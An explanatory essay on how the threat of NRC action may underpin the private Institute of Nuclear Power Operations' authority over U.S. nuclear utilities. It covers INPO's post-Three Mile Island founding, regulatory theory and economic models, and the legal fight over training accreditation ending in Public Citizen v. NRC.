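# The threat of federal regulation behind INPO's authority over American nuclear plants

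## What the NRC and INPO are, and what is claimed about them

Two organizations inspect U.S. commercial nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that writes the safety rules, issues the license a reactor needs to operate, and can fine companies that break the rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, not-for-profit body in Atlanta. The utilities that run the plants founded it in 1979 and still fund it. INPO has no legal power over the utilities, but they rarely ignore its evaluators' findings. A common explanation is that the NRC backs INPO, so a utility that ignores INPO can expect the NRC to follow up.

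### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

The NRC began work in January 1975, when it took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and policed nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the core. The operators, whose instruments did not clearly show the leak, cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, point out that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on. After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for training,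 testing and licensing operators, and expanded its resident inspector program so that at least two inspectors worked permanently at each site.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission (1979) delivered its findings on October 30 of that year. The commission's twelve members traced the accident mainly to people rather than equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. In the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, they called for strict standards from a new regulatory agency. But because "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", they said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". They named the "recently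 created" INPO as a possible organization to do this.

So INPO came before the report often given as its origin. William Lee, the president of Duke Power and chairman of INPO's board, explained the sequence to the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting on March 11, 1980, transcribed in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). Lee said that by April and May of 1979 many executives saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, because until then they had equated safety with compliance. INPO now says the Kemeny Commission also influenced the decision, which is possible, since the inquiry was under way while the utilities were organizing. Companies would have moved early whether they feared the rules to come or were reacting to another company's loss of a reactor.

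INPO's founders considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. They set a budget of $11 million for 1980 and divided it among members by points, at roughly $39,000 a point. Each member was assigned one point for joining, one for each plant site and half a point for each reactor. By the March meeting, 54 of about 64 eligible organizations had already paid, and none had refused. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a set of slides by a former president of INPO, describes the recruitment more harshly, as an "ultimatum" of mandatory membership.

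### The two bodies side by side

INPO describes its current work in the third part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's 22 members include every organization licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The table compares the NRC and INPO.

| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Federal agency with powers under the Atomic Energy Act | Private corporation with no legal authority over utilities |
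| Who pays | Congress appropriates the money and recovers most of it through fees on licensees | Member utilities, through dues of about $110 million a year |
| Who inspects | Federal inspectors, some of them resident at the plants | INPO's staff, employees on loan from utilities, and peers from other plants |
| Standard | Compliance with federal rules | "Excellence", above the legal minimum |
| What the public sees | Most inspection findings, violations and fines | No evaluation of any individual plant |
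| What it can do to a failing plant | Cite violations, levy fines, issue orders, suspend or revoke the license | Press the chief executive, then the board of directors; suspend membership |

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. It compares the plant with published objectives in fifteen areas of performance, then gives the utility a written report with areas for improvement and an overall numerical grade. About 375 people work at INPO, including those on loan, and INPO expected the industry to supply another 650 for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from one plant may therefore evaluate maintenance at another, then have their own plant's maintenance evaluated a year later.

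In 1980 Wilkinson told the NRC's commissioners that INPO's benchmarks would represent the best performance found anywhere in the industry, so a plant could obey every federal rule and still fall well short. The NRC cannot fine a utility just for missing those benchmarks. If the threat of NRC action backs an INPO finding of that kind, it does so indirectly, because a plant that INPO marks down is perhaps more likely to have violations as well, or to have the sort of event that brings in many federal inspectors. When a finding is itself a violation, INPO first leaves the utility to report it, but accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC is told if the utility does not.

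Wilkinson originally expected evaluation results to become part of the public record. Lee said that each utility would decide, and that every one he had spoken to meant to publish. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes how the evaluations were kept confidential instead. Reports went to member utilities and to one of the industry's insurers, and the NRC's resident inspectors could read them but not take them away. INPO's officials argued that publicity would make people at the plants less candid and utilities more defensive, so that they would do what the rules required and no more. They also thought that it would turn INPO into a regulator. They may be right, but confidentiality also means that nobody outside the industry can count how often a utility has disregarded a finding,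 and that much of the evidence on INPO's influence comes from people with a stake in it.

When a member resists, INPO raises the pressure in steps. Its chief executive speaks to the utility's chief executive and, if that fails, to the utility's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO may suspend the utility's membership. The same policy applies when the National Nuclear Accrediting Board puts a plant's training programs on probation or withdraws their accreditation.

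### The memorandums of agreement

The NRC and INPO have had written agreements since the early 1980s. In June 1981, Dircks informed the NRC's commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on collecting and sharing operating data (*Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, 1981). Later versions widened the scope, and the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) covers security as well as safety. The NRC scheduled a meeting with INPO for August 26, 2026 under a version dated December 1, 2022.

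The October 1988 version shows most clearly what each side wanted. The full text is in the NRC's file on a 1990 letter from Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who forwarded a complaint from a citizens' group in upstate New York that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog. Under the 1988 terms, INPO gives the NRC access to its evaluation reports, at the plants or in Atlanta, and lets NRC staff observe evaluations if the host utility agrees. The NRC intends to avoid duplicating INPO's evaluations and to protect INPO's documents from disclosure. It will not use coordination meetings to obtain INPO's advice on policy, and it places the minutes of those meetings in its public document room.

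Under one clause, the NRC will pursue the correction of INPO's findings mainly where a potentially significant safety problem leaves it "no other reasonable alternative" in meeting its legal duties. The reason given is that INPO "has its own system for obtaining member corrective action". The NRC applies the same enforcement policy to violations found through an INPO evaluation as to those a utility identifies itself.

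The memorandum states that it "is not intended to be an enforceable agreement or contract", and that the NRC may depart from its terms whenever it thinks this necessary or appropriate to its regulatory duties. So a utility cannot hold the NRC to its policy of restraint, and INPO cannot require the NRC to enforce a finding. This partly supports and partly weakens the explanation under test, because a background threat requires that the NRC be free to step in, but its stated policy is to do so seldom.

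### The claim and its two forms

The claim is that INPO's findings are hard to ignore because the NRC stands behind INPO. Political scientists call such arrangements self-regulation in the "shadow of hierarchy". INPO's leaders tend to explain its success differently. In the NRC report, INPO lists six characteristics that make its model effective, including confidentiality and the engagement of chief executives, but the threat of federal action is not among them. In the slides, Ellis describes INPO as complementing the NRC and sharing its burden. The omission of the threat proves little, because INPO has always taken care not to look like an arm of the government and so has good reason to leave it out.

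The 1980 transcript is more suggestive. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had thought INPO's inspections were meant to decide who could buy insurance, but learned that the tie was looser than that. Lee replied that utilities would conform with or without the tie, because "your reaction" would affect their ability to raise money, and that he was not worried about the exact size of "the stick". The typescript is rough, and "your reaction" may be a mishearing. If Lee did say those words to the commissioners, he was telling them that their response to a bad evaluation would frighten a utility's lenders.

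The threat of federal regulation takes two forms, which put pressure on different people. The industry-wide threat is that government will impose stricter rules on every company if self-regulation fails. The firm-specific threat is that government will act against one company or plant because of its own conduct.

In March 1980 the industry-wide threat was already becoming real. The NRC was working on its post-accident action plan, and Lee mentioned an estimate that one such plan would take 13,000 person-years to carry out. He ended by asking the commissioners to set priorities before bulletins and orders took up the time of the people who were supposed to be running the plants. But a single careless utility bears only a fraction of the cost of new rules for everybody, so the industry-wide threat gives it less reason to improve than it gives the other utilities to pressure it. The firm-specific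 threat falls on the careless utility alone, but it requires more of the NRC, which has to learn that a particular plant is in trouble and then be willing to act.

### Rival explanations

Utilities could also obey INPO for reasons other than the threat of federal regulation. One is that an accident at any plant damages public trust in all of them. Lee called this the utilities' "interdependence", and INPO still gives it as the industry's motive for supporting the organization.

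Insurance is another source of INPO's authority. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, receives INPO's evaluation reports, and INPO confirms in its account that the results affect what members pay.

Chief executives also put pressure on one another. They hear the results of INPO's evaluations, sit on its board and meet at a yearly conference. The GAO auditors described INPO as a catalyst for peer pressure among its members.

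Finally, plants have a commercial reason to follow INPO. A reactor earns money only while it runs, and many of the habits INPO teaches keep it running. The median American plant now produces more than 93 percent of its possible output.

These causes are hard to tell apart because they affected every utility at the same time. From 1980 each operating utility held a federal license, belonged to INPO or was about to, had peers who feared the next accident, and wanted its reactors on line. The new insurance for replacement power was due to start that spring. There was no comparison group of American plants with INPO but no NRC, or with a strong regulator but no INPO. Plants did improve after 1980, but each of these causes could explain the improvement.

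The causes also overlap. Utilities feared a second accident partly because of the regulation that would follow, so the shared-fate explanation already includes the threat of regulation to the whole industry. A chief executive who scolds a colleague may be passing on a fear of the NRC, and a lender who treats a badly run plant as a greater risk may be accounting for the chance that federal regulators will shut it down. An explanation that credits peer pressure can therefore correctly describe who spoke to whom without explaining why anyone listened.

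Some observations would still distinguish these explanations. If INPO's authority depends on the federal threat, its findings should carry less weight where the regulator is weak or withdraws, even though accidents remain just as frightening and reliable plants just as profitable. Researchers can test this by looking at periods when the NRC cuts its inspections, and at countries or industries where peers review one another without a comparable agency behind them. If peer reviewers keep their influence in those cases, the threat matters less than claimed.

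The two forms of threat should also produce different evidence. If the threat is firm-specific, the records of individual plants should show managers citing the NRC as their reason for acting on INPO findings, federal orders against companies that ignored INPO's warnings, and faster responses where the NRC is already watching. If the threat is industry-wide, support for INPO should rise when Congress or the NRC is considering new rules and fall when neither is, and the pressure should come more from other utilities than from the government.

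Commercial gain and insurance are easier to isolate in principle, because neither gives a utility much reason to accept a recommendation that costs money, adds nothing to output and does not change its insurance premium. A record of how utilities treated such recommendations would be the strongest evidence, but INPO's confidentiality makes it unavailable.

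## Theory: how a threat of regulation can make voluntary rules bind

Companies sometimes follow voluntary rules because they expect a law to be passed if they don't. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain when this happens.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Even when any one party to a negotiation can block a deal that would leave the group better off, people coordinate far more often than that veto would suggest. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, attributed this to the setting in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993), arguing that negotiations go better inside a hierarchical organization or a network of people already used to cooperating. Two units of a ministry that cannot agree know that the minister may decide for them, so each has a reason to settle while it still has a say. Companies drafting a common standard are in a similar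 position when a legislature could write one for them. Kazama, of Doshisha University in Kyoto, credits the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" to Scharpf's work of 1993 and 1997.

Many later writers dropped the network half of the idea. Meyer, in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes a widespread assumption that industries regulate themselves well only under a credible threat from the state. But if a cooperative network can do the same job as a hierarchy, the utilities' dependence on one another might hold INPO together without help from the NRC. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, similarly argue that something else can replace the state's threat even where governments are too weak to enforce rules.

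Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, apply the idea to industries that make their own rules. By hierarchy they mean the decisions of legislatures and executives. Legislators can threaten companies with an unwelcome law, and the companies respond according to how likely they think it is to pass and what they expect it to contain. Héritier and Lehmkuhl treat government as a principal and the private body as its agent. Two of their hypotheses matter for nuclear power. One is that government finds it harder to control the private body in a technically complex field. The other, which their case studies supported, is that principals who disagree among themselves have less control. Congress, the White House and the NRC's commissioners do not always want the same thing from the nuclear industry.

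Several other arrangements look similar from outside. In delegation, government hands a private body a task and keeps some control over how the body does it. In co-regulation, officials and companies write the rules together. Self-regulation in the strict sense leaves officials out, and INPO's performance objectives are closest to this. Wolf, Collin and Coni-Zimmer (2017), in *Legitimization of Private and Public Regulation*, place all three on a continuum and hold that even purely private schemes operate under some public shadow, because the state can in theory always intervene. But a shadow over every industry cannot explain why some regulate themselves well and others badly. Industries differ in how likely the state is to step in and how much that would hurt them.

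Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence the agency that oversees them until it serves their interests. Capture and an effective threat of regulation can both result in few orders and few fines, but they differ in whether officials would step in after a serious lapse. The citizens' group whose complaint Senator D'Amato forwarded in 1990 feared something like capture. The NRC's stated policy of leaving INPO to handle most of its own findings is consistent with both.

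### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why a regulator that seldom punishes may still need the power to punish severely. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where inspectors try to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones. At the top, it suspends the company's license and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

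The harshest steps a regulator can take affect how companies respond to the mildest. A manager who ignores a warning letter is betting that the regulator will go no further, and that bet is riskier when the regulator could do more. Inspectors who could ultimately close a company can therefore be polite, and the company has reason to settle early, while the consequences are still small. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned about regulators with only one, drastic sanction. Officials hesitate to close a company because doing so hurts its workers and customers. Managers know this, and anything short of a catastrophe goes unpunished. Smaller penalties help make the threat of the largest one believable, because a regulator that has already imposed them looks capable of going further.

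Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and increasingly rigid government regulation above it. It describes a threat to the entire industry, while the pyramid of warnings, fines and license actions describes a threat to a single firm. INPO's own strongest sanction is suspension of membership, which does not directly stop a reactor from running. If the theory is right, the NRC supplies the stronger sanctions that INPO lacks.

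### The economics of voluntary agreements

Economists have put similar reasoning into equations, mostly to explain why polluters clean up before anyone makes them. Suppose that a company can reach a level of protection q at a cost C(q), and that a law would require the level L. If the company expects the law to pass with probability p unless it agrees to do something, and cares only about its expected costs, it will accept any voluntary level for which

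C(q) ≤ p × C(L).

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, showed that when a regulator deals with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both. The firm generally does more under the agreement as p, the chance of the law, rises. Even a modest threat can achieve a good deal if the last improvements cost the most. For example, if costs rise with the square of q, the level of protection, then half the protection costs a quarter as much, so a company facing a 25 percent chance of the law would accept up to half of what the law would require.

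A threat of regulation can work without a signed agreement. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled companies acting on their own in a three-stage game. First, the companies choose how much pollution to cut, and they cannot reverse that choice. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter rule. Finally, the companies compete under whatever rules result. Because lobbying is expensive, consumers will accept somewhat smaller cuts than they could win by lobbying, and the companies can prevent the lobbying by cutting just that much.

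How much the companies do depends on how hard it is for consumers to organize. If organizing is too hard, the companies can safely do nothing. As it gets easier they do more, but if it becomes very easy they may give up on voluntary action, because nothing they would be willing to offer could keep consumers out of politics. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data, where states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases of toxic chemicals relative to their industrial output.

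INPO's founding looks more like this game than like a bargain, except that the utilities did not head off new rules.

Companies do not always make more voluntary effort when a law becomes more likely. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a bill that may fail even after campaigners have paid to fight for it. When the bill is unlikely to pass, a small voluntary effort is enough to keep the campaigners from fighting for it. When the bill is almost certain to pass, the companies do nearly everything it would require. In between, satisfying the campaigners can cost the companies more than risking the vote, so they do nothing.

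If a law would require 0.5 units of abatement and a campaign costs 0.02, their formulas imply that companies cut 0.10 units when the bill has a 5 percent chance of passing, nothing at 50 percent, and 0.48 units at 95 percent. So if utilities did less for INPO in a year when Congress was growing more hostile, that alone would not refute the theory.

### Free-riding and a worked example

The logic is simplest with one company, because when there are several, each would like the others to make the cuts. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. If both firms voluntarily cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one cuts voluntarily, it has to go down to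 6 units to meet the target and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 units and earns $100. If neither cuts voluntarily, both pay the tax and earn $64 each.

Each firm does best when the other makes all the cuts, but would still rather make them alone than pay the tax. In equilibrium, one firm therefore makes all the cuts and the other free-rides, but they still meet the target. Dawson and Segerson reach a similar result for larger industries.

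This is less reassuring for nuclear safety. One firm's extra cuts in pollution can make up for another firm's inaction, but extra care at one nuclear plant does not prevent an accident at another. A scheme that the least willing utilities ignore fails at the plants where an accident is most likely.

Maxwell and colleagues found that free-riding narrows, but does not eliminate, the conditions under which companies head off regulation. A company will still do its share if it believes that doing so will determine whether the industry avoids regulation, though this is often hard to believe in a large industry.

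The following figures are invented for illustration. Twenty utilities each spend $10 million on self-regulation, and a federal rule would cost each of them another $40 million. The industry as a whole gains by regulating itself if the failure of self-regulation would raise the probability of the rule by more than 25 percentage points, because 25 percent of $40 million is $10 million. If failure would raise the probability by 50 points, each utility spends $10 million on self-regulation and saves $20 million in expected costs.

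Now suppose that one utility drops out while the other 19 stay in, and that this makes the rule only 2 percentage points more likely. The utility saves $10 million and adds $0.8 million to its expected costs, leaving it $9.2 million ahead. But the higher risk of a rule costs the twenty utilities $16 million in total, which is more than the one that leaves saves. The other 19 therefore have good reason to press it to stay, but it has little reason to agree if they have no way to hurt it.

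A firm-specific threat raises a utility's expected loss from dropping out. Suppose that dropping out also brings a 2 percent chance that the NRC closes the utility's plant for a long period, at a loss of $600 million. That adds $12 million to the expected loss.

| Effect on the utility of dropping out | Industry-wide threat only | Firm-specific threat added |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on self-regulation | $10 million | $10 million |
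| Expected cost of a rule for everyone | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected cost of NRC action against this utility | None | $12 million |
| Net result | Gains $9.2 million | Loses $2.8 million |

The utility now stays in, even though the chance of the NRC acting against it is only 2 percent. The break-even point is about 1.5 percent, so the utility would drop out if its managers came to believe the chance was 1 percent. The example also assumes that managers judge a small chance of a huge loss by its expected cost, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. A chief executive might fear the loss more than that if a long shutdown would probably get them fired, or less if they are about to retire.

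### Four conditions of credibility

To act against a utility, the NRC must have the legal power, learn about the lapse, want to respond, and have enough staff to do so in time. The 2 percent in the example is the combined chance of all four. If the legal power is certain, this could be the product of a 10 percent chance that the NRC finds out, a 25 percent chance that it wants to act once it knows, and an 80 percent chance that it manages to act in time. If any of these chances falls by half, the utility drops out.

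Legal power is the easiest of the four to check, because it is written down. But it has to cover the conduct in question, and much of what INPO asks for lies outside the federal rules.

Political will depends partly on how much it costs the government to carry out the threat. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006), a study of the threat of a tax on polluted farm runoff, treats the threat as credible if imposing the tax costs little compared with the benefit. Closing a reactor can be expensive for the public as well as the utility, since somebody has to replace the electricity. Officials may therefore be more willing to close a plant that has already stopped running than one supplying power in a heat wave.

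Capacity means having enough inspectors, engineers and lawyers, and being able to act quickly. A manager who expects to leave the job in two years may not worry about a rule that would take six years to write.

Knowledge is probably the hardest condition to meet in a field this technical. *Decentring Regulation* (Black 2001) lists information failure among the standard explanations of why regulation goes wrong, because governments often know too little to identify the causes of a problem or detect violations. The NRC gets some of its knowledge from INPO, whose evaluations NRC inspectors may read. INPO therefore helps make the threat of federal regulation credible. A franker evaluation puts more pressure on the utility, but it also gives the utility a reason to be less frank with the next evaluators.

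The effect of the threat ultimately depends on what managers believe. They may keep fearing an agency that has lost half its inspectors, or dismiss one that has just become more aggressive, until something happens at a plant they know.

### From threat to compliance

If utilities follow INPO's advice because of a federal threat, the NRC must be willing to impose a penalty worse than the burden of following that advice. A utility may suspect that the NRC is bluffing. If it ignores a warning and nothing happens, it learns that the threat was empty, and other utilities may learn the same. Ayres and Braithwaite propose using smaller sanctions often enough that companies believe the regulator would use the larger ones. This works only if the smaller sanctions are severe enough to matter, and a modest fine may not deter a company that earns far more by keeping its reactor running.

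For the threat to work, ignoring INPO must also make federal action more likely. Since that link is indirect, a utility could try to satisfy the NRC and treat INPO as a nuisance. If utilities listen to INPO because a poor evaluation may be a warning of trouble with the NRC, they should care most about findings that suggest a future NRC violation and much less about the rest.

The threat then has to last, and self-regulation can wear it away. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, modelled a regulator that can raise the probability p of a new law by working harder for it, at a cost γ(p). The regulator keeps going until the cost of a little more probability equals what the law would add:

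γ′(p) = U(q\*) − U(r).

Here U(q\*) is the net benefit to society of the best possible law, and U(r) is the benefit of what the firm already does voluntarily. As the firm does more, the gap shrinks and the regulator pushes less. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programs also made voters, activists and officials less keen on strict rules. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that European industries that had headed off legislation then carried out their promises under weak government control.

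Segerson and Wu point out that if farmers meet the target once and face no further threat, they stop making the effort, unless what they did is hard to undo. Similarly, a utility that has built a control-room simulator will probably keep it, but the habit of reporting small faults can disappear in a few years. Effort should fade more under the industry-wide threat, which depends on public attention, than under the firm-specific one, because each reactor still needs its license after Congress has lost interest.

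The last premise is that fear of the NRC produces the kind of performance INPO wants. But INPO asks for excellence, and a threat to punish violations gives a utility no direct reason to do more than the rules require. The threat could even weaken a utility's wish to do better. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing people who already want to do the right thing can make them resentful and turn compliance into a contest with the regulator. INPO's officials feared a similar effect from publishing evaluations. This is a serious objection to the idea that the threat explains everything INPO achieves. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that most utilities are moved by pride, profit and the opinion of other chief executives, and that the threat matters mainly for the few that are not.

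### What the theory predicts

Each of the four conditions should matter separately. If the NRC loses inspectors but keeps its legal powers, any loss of INPO's influence should appear first at plants whose managers were already close to the break-even point. A well-run plant might hardly react. Open disagreement among Congress, the White House and the NRC should also weaken INPO, even if the law stays the same.

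After the NRC closes a plant or refuses to let one restart, utilities elsewhere should respond to INPO more quickly for a while, then more slowly as the memory fades. Long periods without such sanctions are harder to interpret, because officials would rarely have to carry out a threat that everyone believed. A more useful test is whether the NRC eventually acted against utilities that disregarded INPO for years.

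When the threat of regulation is directed only at the industry as a whole, companies should be willing to join a private body, pay for it and agree to its standards, while the worst performers continue to lag. A peer-review body that isn't backed by a licensing agency should therefore find it easier to recruit members than to improve their performance. A threat against individual companies should have its largest effect on the worst performers.

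If utilities improve mainly because they fear the NRC, their improvement should level off near the point needed to avoid NRC action. Continued spending well beyond that point would need another explanation. The strongest evidence against the fear explanation would be a resistant utility that gave in to INPO when its managers knew the NRC could not or would not act.

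## The legal record: how INPO accreditation became a way to satisfy federal law

A utility can meet a federal training requirement by keeping its programs accredited by INPO. INPO's plant evaluations have no such legal standing, so INPO and the NRC are most closely tied in training. The arrangement took ten years to settle, and the public record from that time shows who wanted a binding rule, who resisted it and what the NRC offered in return.

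### Section 306 and INPO's head start

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law on January 7, 1983, deals mainly with the disposal of spent fuel, but Section 306, sponsored by Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut, covers training. It gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training and qualifications of plant staff. According to the text at Counsel Stack, these had to cover simulator training and tests for operators, the NRC's requalification exams, and "instructional requirements" for the utilities' own training programs. Because guidance is normally advisory and requirements are normally binding, lawyers could later argue over whether Congress had demanded a binding rule.

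INPO planned to accredit training programs before Congress passed the law. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a staff history, an NRC task force had heard about the plans by October 1979. In December 1981 the Department of Energy told Congress that INPO's program could adequately train operators and supervisors, but Congress still set its deadline.

To get a program accredited, a utility first evaluates it and sends INPO a report. An INPO team then visits the plant, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit the program. The board held its first formal meeting in August 1983 at INPO's headquarters and accredited five programs at the Oconee station of Duke Power, William Lee's company. That summer, NRC staff were already briefing the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety about the rule changes that Section 306 required, according to the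 NRC's *ACRS Report on Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1983).

### The staff's proposal and the industry's objection

On February 13, 1984, five weeks after the statutory deadline, the NRC staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule. It would have required a "systems approach to training", a method the staff took from the Department of Defense. To train maintenance electricians, for example, a utility would list the tasks of the job, decide which skills the electricians needed, teach those skills and test them. It would then revise the course if trained electricians kept making mistakes. The NRC would judge whether the utilities' programs were suitable and effective.

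Eugene Wilkinson, who was about to retire as INPO's president, asked the commissioners later that month to wait until the industry could draft its own proposals. He warned that a rule would stop most of the industry's work on accreditation and "end the march to excellence". In April an official of the Nuclear Utility Management and Human Resources Committee (NUMARC), a new body representing the utilities, told the commissioners that a rule would "destroy industry initiative", because utilities would do no more than it required. The industry conceded that the NRC had to issue some rules under Section 306, but insisted that a policy statement would be enough for training.

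Wilkinson's warning is puzzling, because the proposed rule left the content of training to the utilities and used much the same method as INPO's program. He may have meant that utilities had few training specialists and would put them to work on federal paperwork. He may also have been bargaining. Or some utilities may have supported accreditation largely in the hope of preventing a rule, in which case a rule would have removed their reason for taking part.

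Accounts of the commissioners' split vote in June 1984 disagree. *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum 2016), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports a 3–2 decision in favor of a policy statement. According to the NRC history, it was the two dissenters who wanted a policy statement. The staff submitted a revised rule in September, so the June vote had not ended the matter.

Both accounts agree that Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented. He accused the industry of pressing for a "feeble approach" and concluded that "the industry is not yet capable of policing its members". He was addressing how much experience the operators on a shift should have, not accreditation, but his conclusion was about self-regulation in general. He had heard INPO's founders describe their plans four years earlier.

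### The utilities' pledge

The utilities eventually promised to have ten training programs at each plant ready for accreditation. The NRC history gives conflicting dates for the promise and its deadline. Its main text puts the promise in December 1984 and the deadline at the end of 1985, while its timeline gives December 1983 and the end of 1986.

The NRC published its policy statement in the Federal Register on March 20, 1985. The text, attached to the NRC's *Memorandum Inviting Comments on Commission Policy Statement on Training and Qualification* (1985), gives each utility until the end of 1986 to send INPO its final self-evaluation reports. The programs did not have to be accredited by then, and the utilities promised only their "best efforts".

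The policy statement does not date the pledge. But a draft dated December 14, 1984, which Chilk (1985) attached to *Staff Requirements*, his record of the commissioners' vote, already reports that all utilities have committed themselves, so they must have done so by then. December 1984 is the more likely date because the history's narrative places the pledge there and NUMARC was still new that spring.

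The difference in dates matters for judging why the utilities acted. In December 1983, the staff had not yet formally proposed anything, though the utilities could have seen a rule coming. By December 1984, they had spent most of a year arguing against one.

### The 1985 policy statement

In January 1985 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York introduced a bill to create a National Academy for Nuclear Safety, which would train the staff of civilian nuclear plants. The bill was harsher on the utilities than the NRC's rule because it would have taken training away from them entirely. It could not have caused the NRC's change of course, because the draft policy statement was already a month old, but it may have helped hold the utilities to their pledge. That September, INPO opened its own academy, the National Academy for Nuclear Training, to run accreditation.

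The commissioners approved the policy statement 5–0 on February 7, 1985, after rejecting changes that Commissioner James Asselstine wanted. The NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation program and agreed to make no new training rules for at least two years, but only as long as the industry's programs "produce the desired results".

The NRC would also generally not cite a utility for training violations if the utility was making reasonable efforts on INPO's program and corrected the problem promptly. The commissioners had to agree to any enforcement action on training during this grace period. The NRC could still penalize willful violations, and it kept its power to issue orders and suspend licenses over a safety problem.

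This resembles the bargain in the economic models of voluntary agreements. *NRC's experiment with plant personnel training*, a conference paper on the decision, called it "the acid test of self-regulation".

The NRC would monitor INPO's accreditation by recommending a member for each accrediting board, sending staff to observe the board's meetings and some of INPO's plant visits, and continuing to inspect training. In 1986 it also wrote its own review criteria so that its staff could check whether INPO's accreditation teams had been thorough.

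The policy mattered immediately to one utility, because federal administrative judges were deciding whether its undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island could restart. The quality of the operators' training was one of the issues. On the day the policy statement appeared in the Federal Register, the judges sent it to the parties and asked how it should affect the decision. They particularly wanted comments on the NRC's endorsement of INPO's voluntary program.

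### Deadlines and public embarrassment

Within five months of the academy's opening, INPO had accredited 131 programs at 31 sites, an average of about four per site out of a full set of ten. The commissioners were impressed but worried about the programs not yet accredited. Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, committed INPO to tight deadlines and said it would publicly identify any utility that missed them. Such a utility, he said, would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

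Pate was willing to make an exception to INPO's usual confidentiality, which suggests that private pressure was not moving every utility fast enough, or at least that he did not expect the commissioners to trust it. Public naming also put pressure on free-riders. The commissioners could not easily have named the utilities that missed INPO's deadlines unless INPO identified them.

The NRC then spent two years checking the results, and audited training at eight utilities with accredited programs. In May 1987 its staff concluded that the industry was making progress. In November 1988 the commissioners issued a revised policy statement that called the program effective and kept the endorsement. But they expanded the NRC's monitoring and stopped overlooking violations while utilities built their programs, since utilities had already had more than three years to do so.

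### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

Public Citizen, founded by Ralph Nader, thought that the NRC had disobeyed Congress. In 1986 it petitioned the agency for binding rules, then sued without waiting for an answer. The commissioners unanimously rejected the petition in early 1987, reasoning that "guidance" need not be mandatory. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Williams, dismissed the suit by Public Citizen and five other groups. It ruled that they had sued too late to challenge the 1985 policy statement and too early to challenge the rejection of the petition.

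The revised policy statement gave Public Citizen another chance to sue. It did so in January 1989 and won on April 17, 1990. Chief Judge Wald (1990) described the question as whether the NRC had to impose mandatory requirements or could issue a policy that encouraged utilities without compelling them. The court relied on the word "requirements" in Section 306. It held that Congress had given the NRC its orders and that "the agency must obey all of them, not merely some".

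The full court declined to rehear the case in June. Judge Williams and three colleagues thought the panel had misread the law, because its reading gave the words "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" no effect. They did not press for a rehearing, partly because Williams expected that the NRC could write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted.

NUMARC's successor, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the government did not. In the *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (1990), Justice Department lawyers agreed with the industry about the law but explained that the NRC expected to do as Williams had suggested. John Roberts, then acting solicitor general and later chief justice, is listed first among those lawyers. On November 26, 1990, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. In an NRC litigation report,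 the agency's lawyers noted that this left the NRC under an order to write binding rules.

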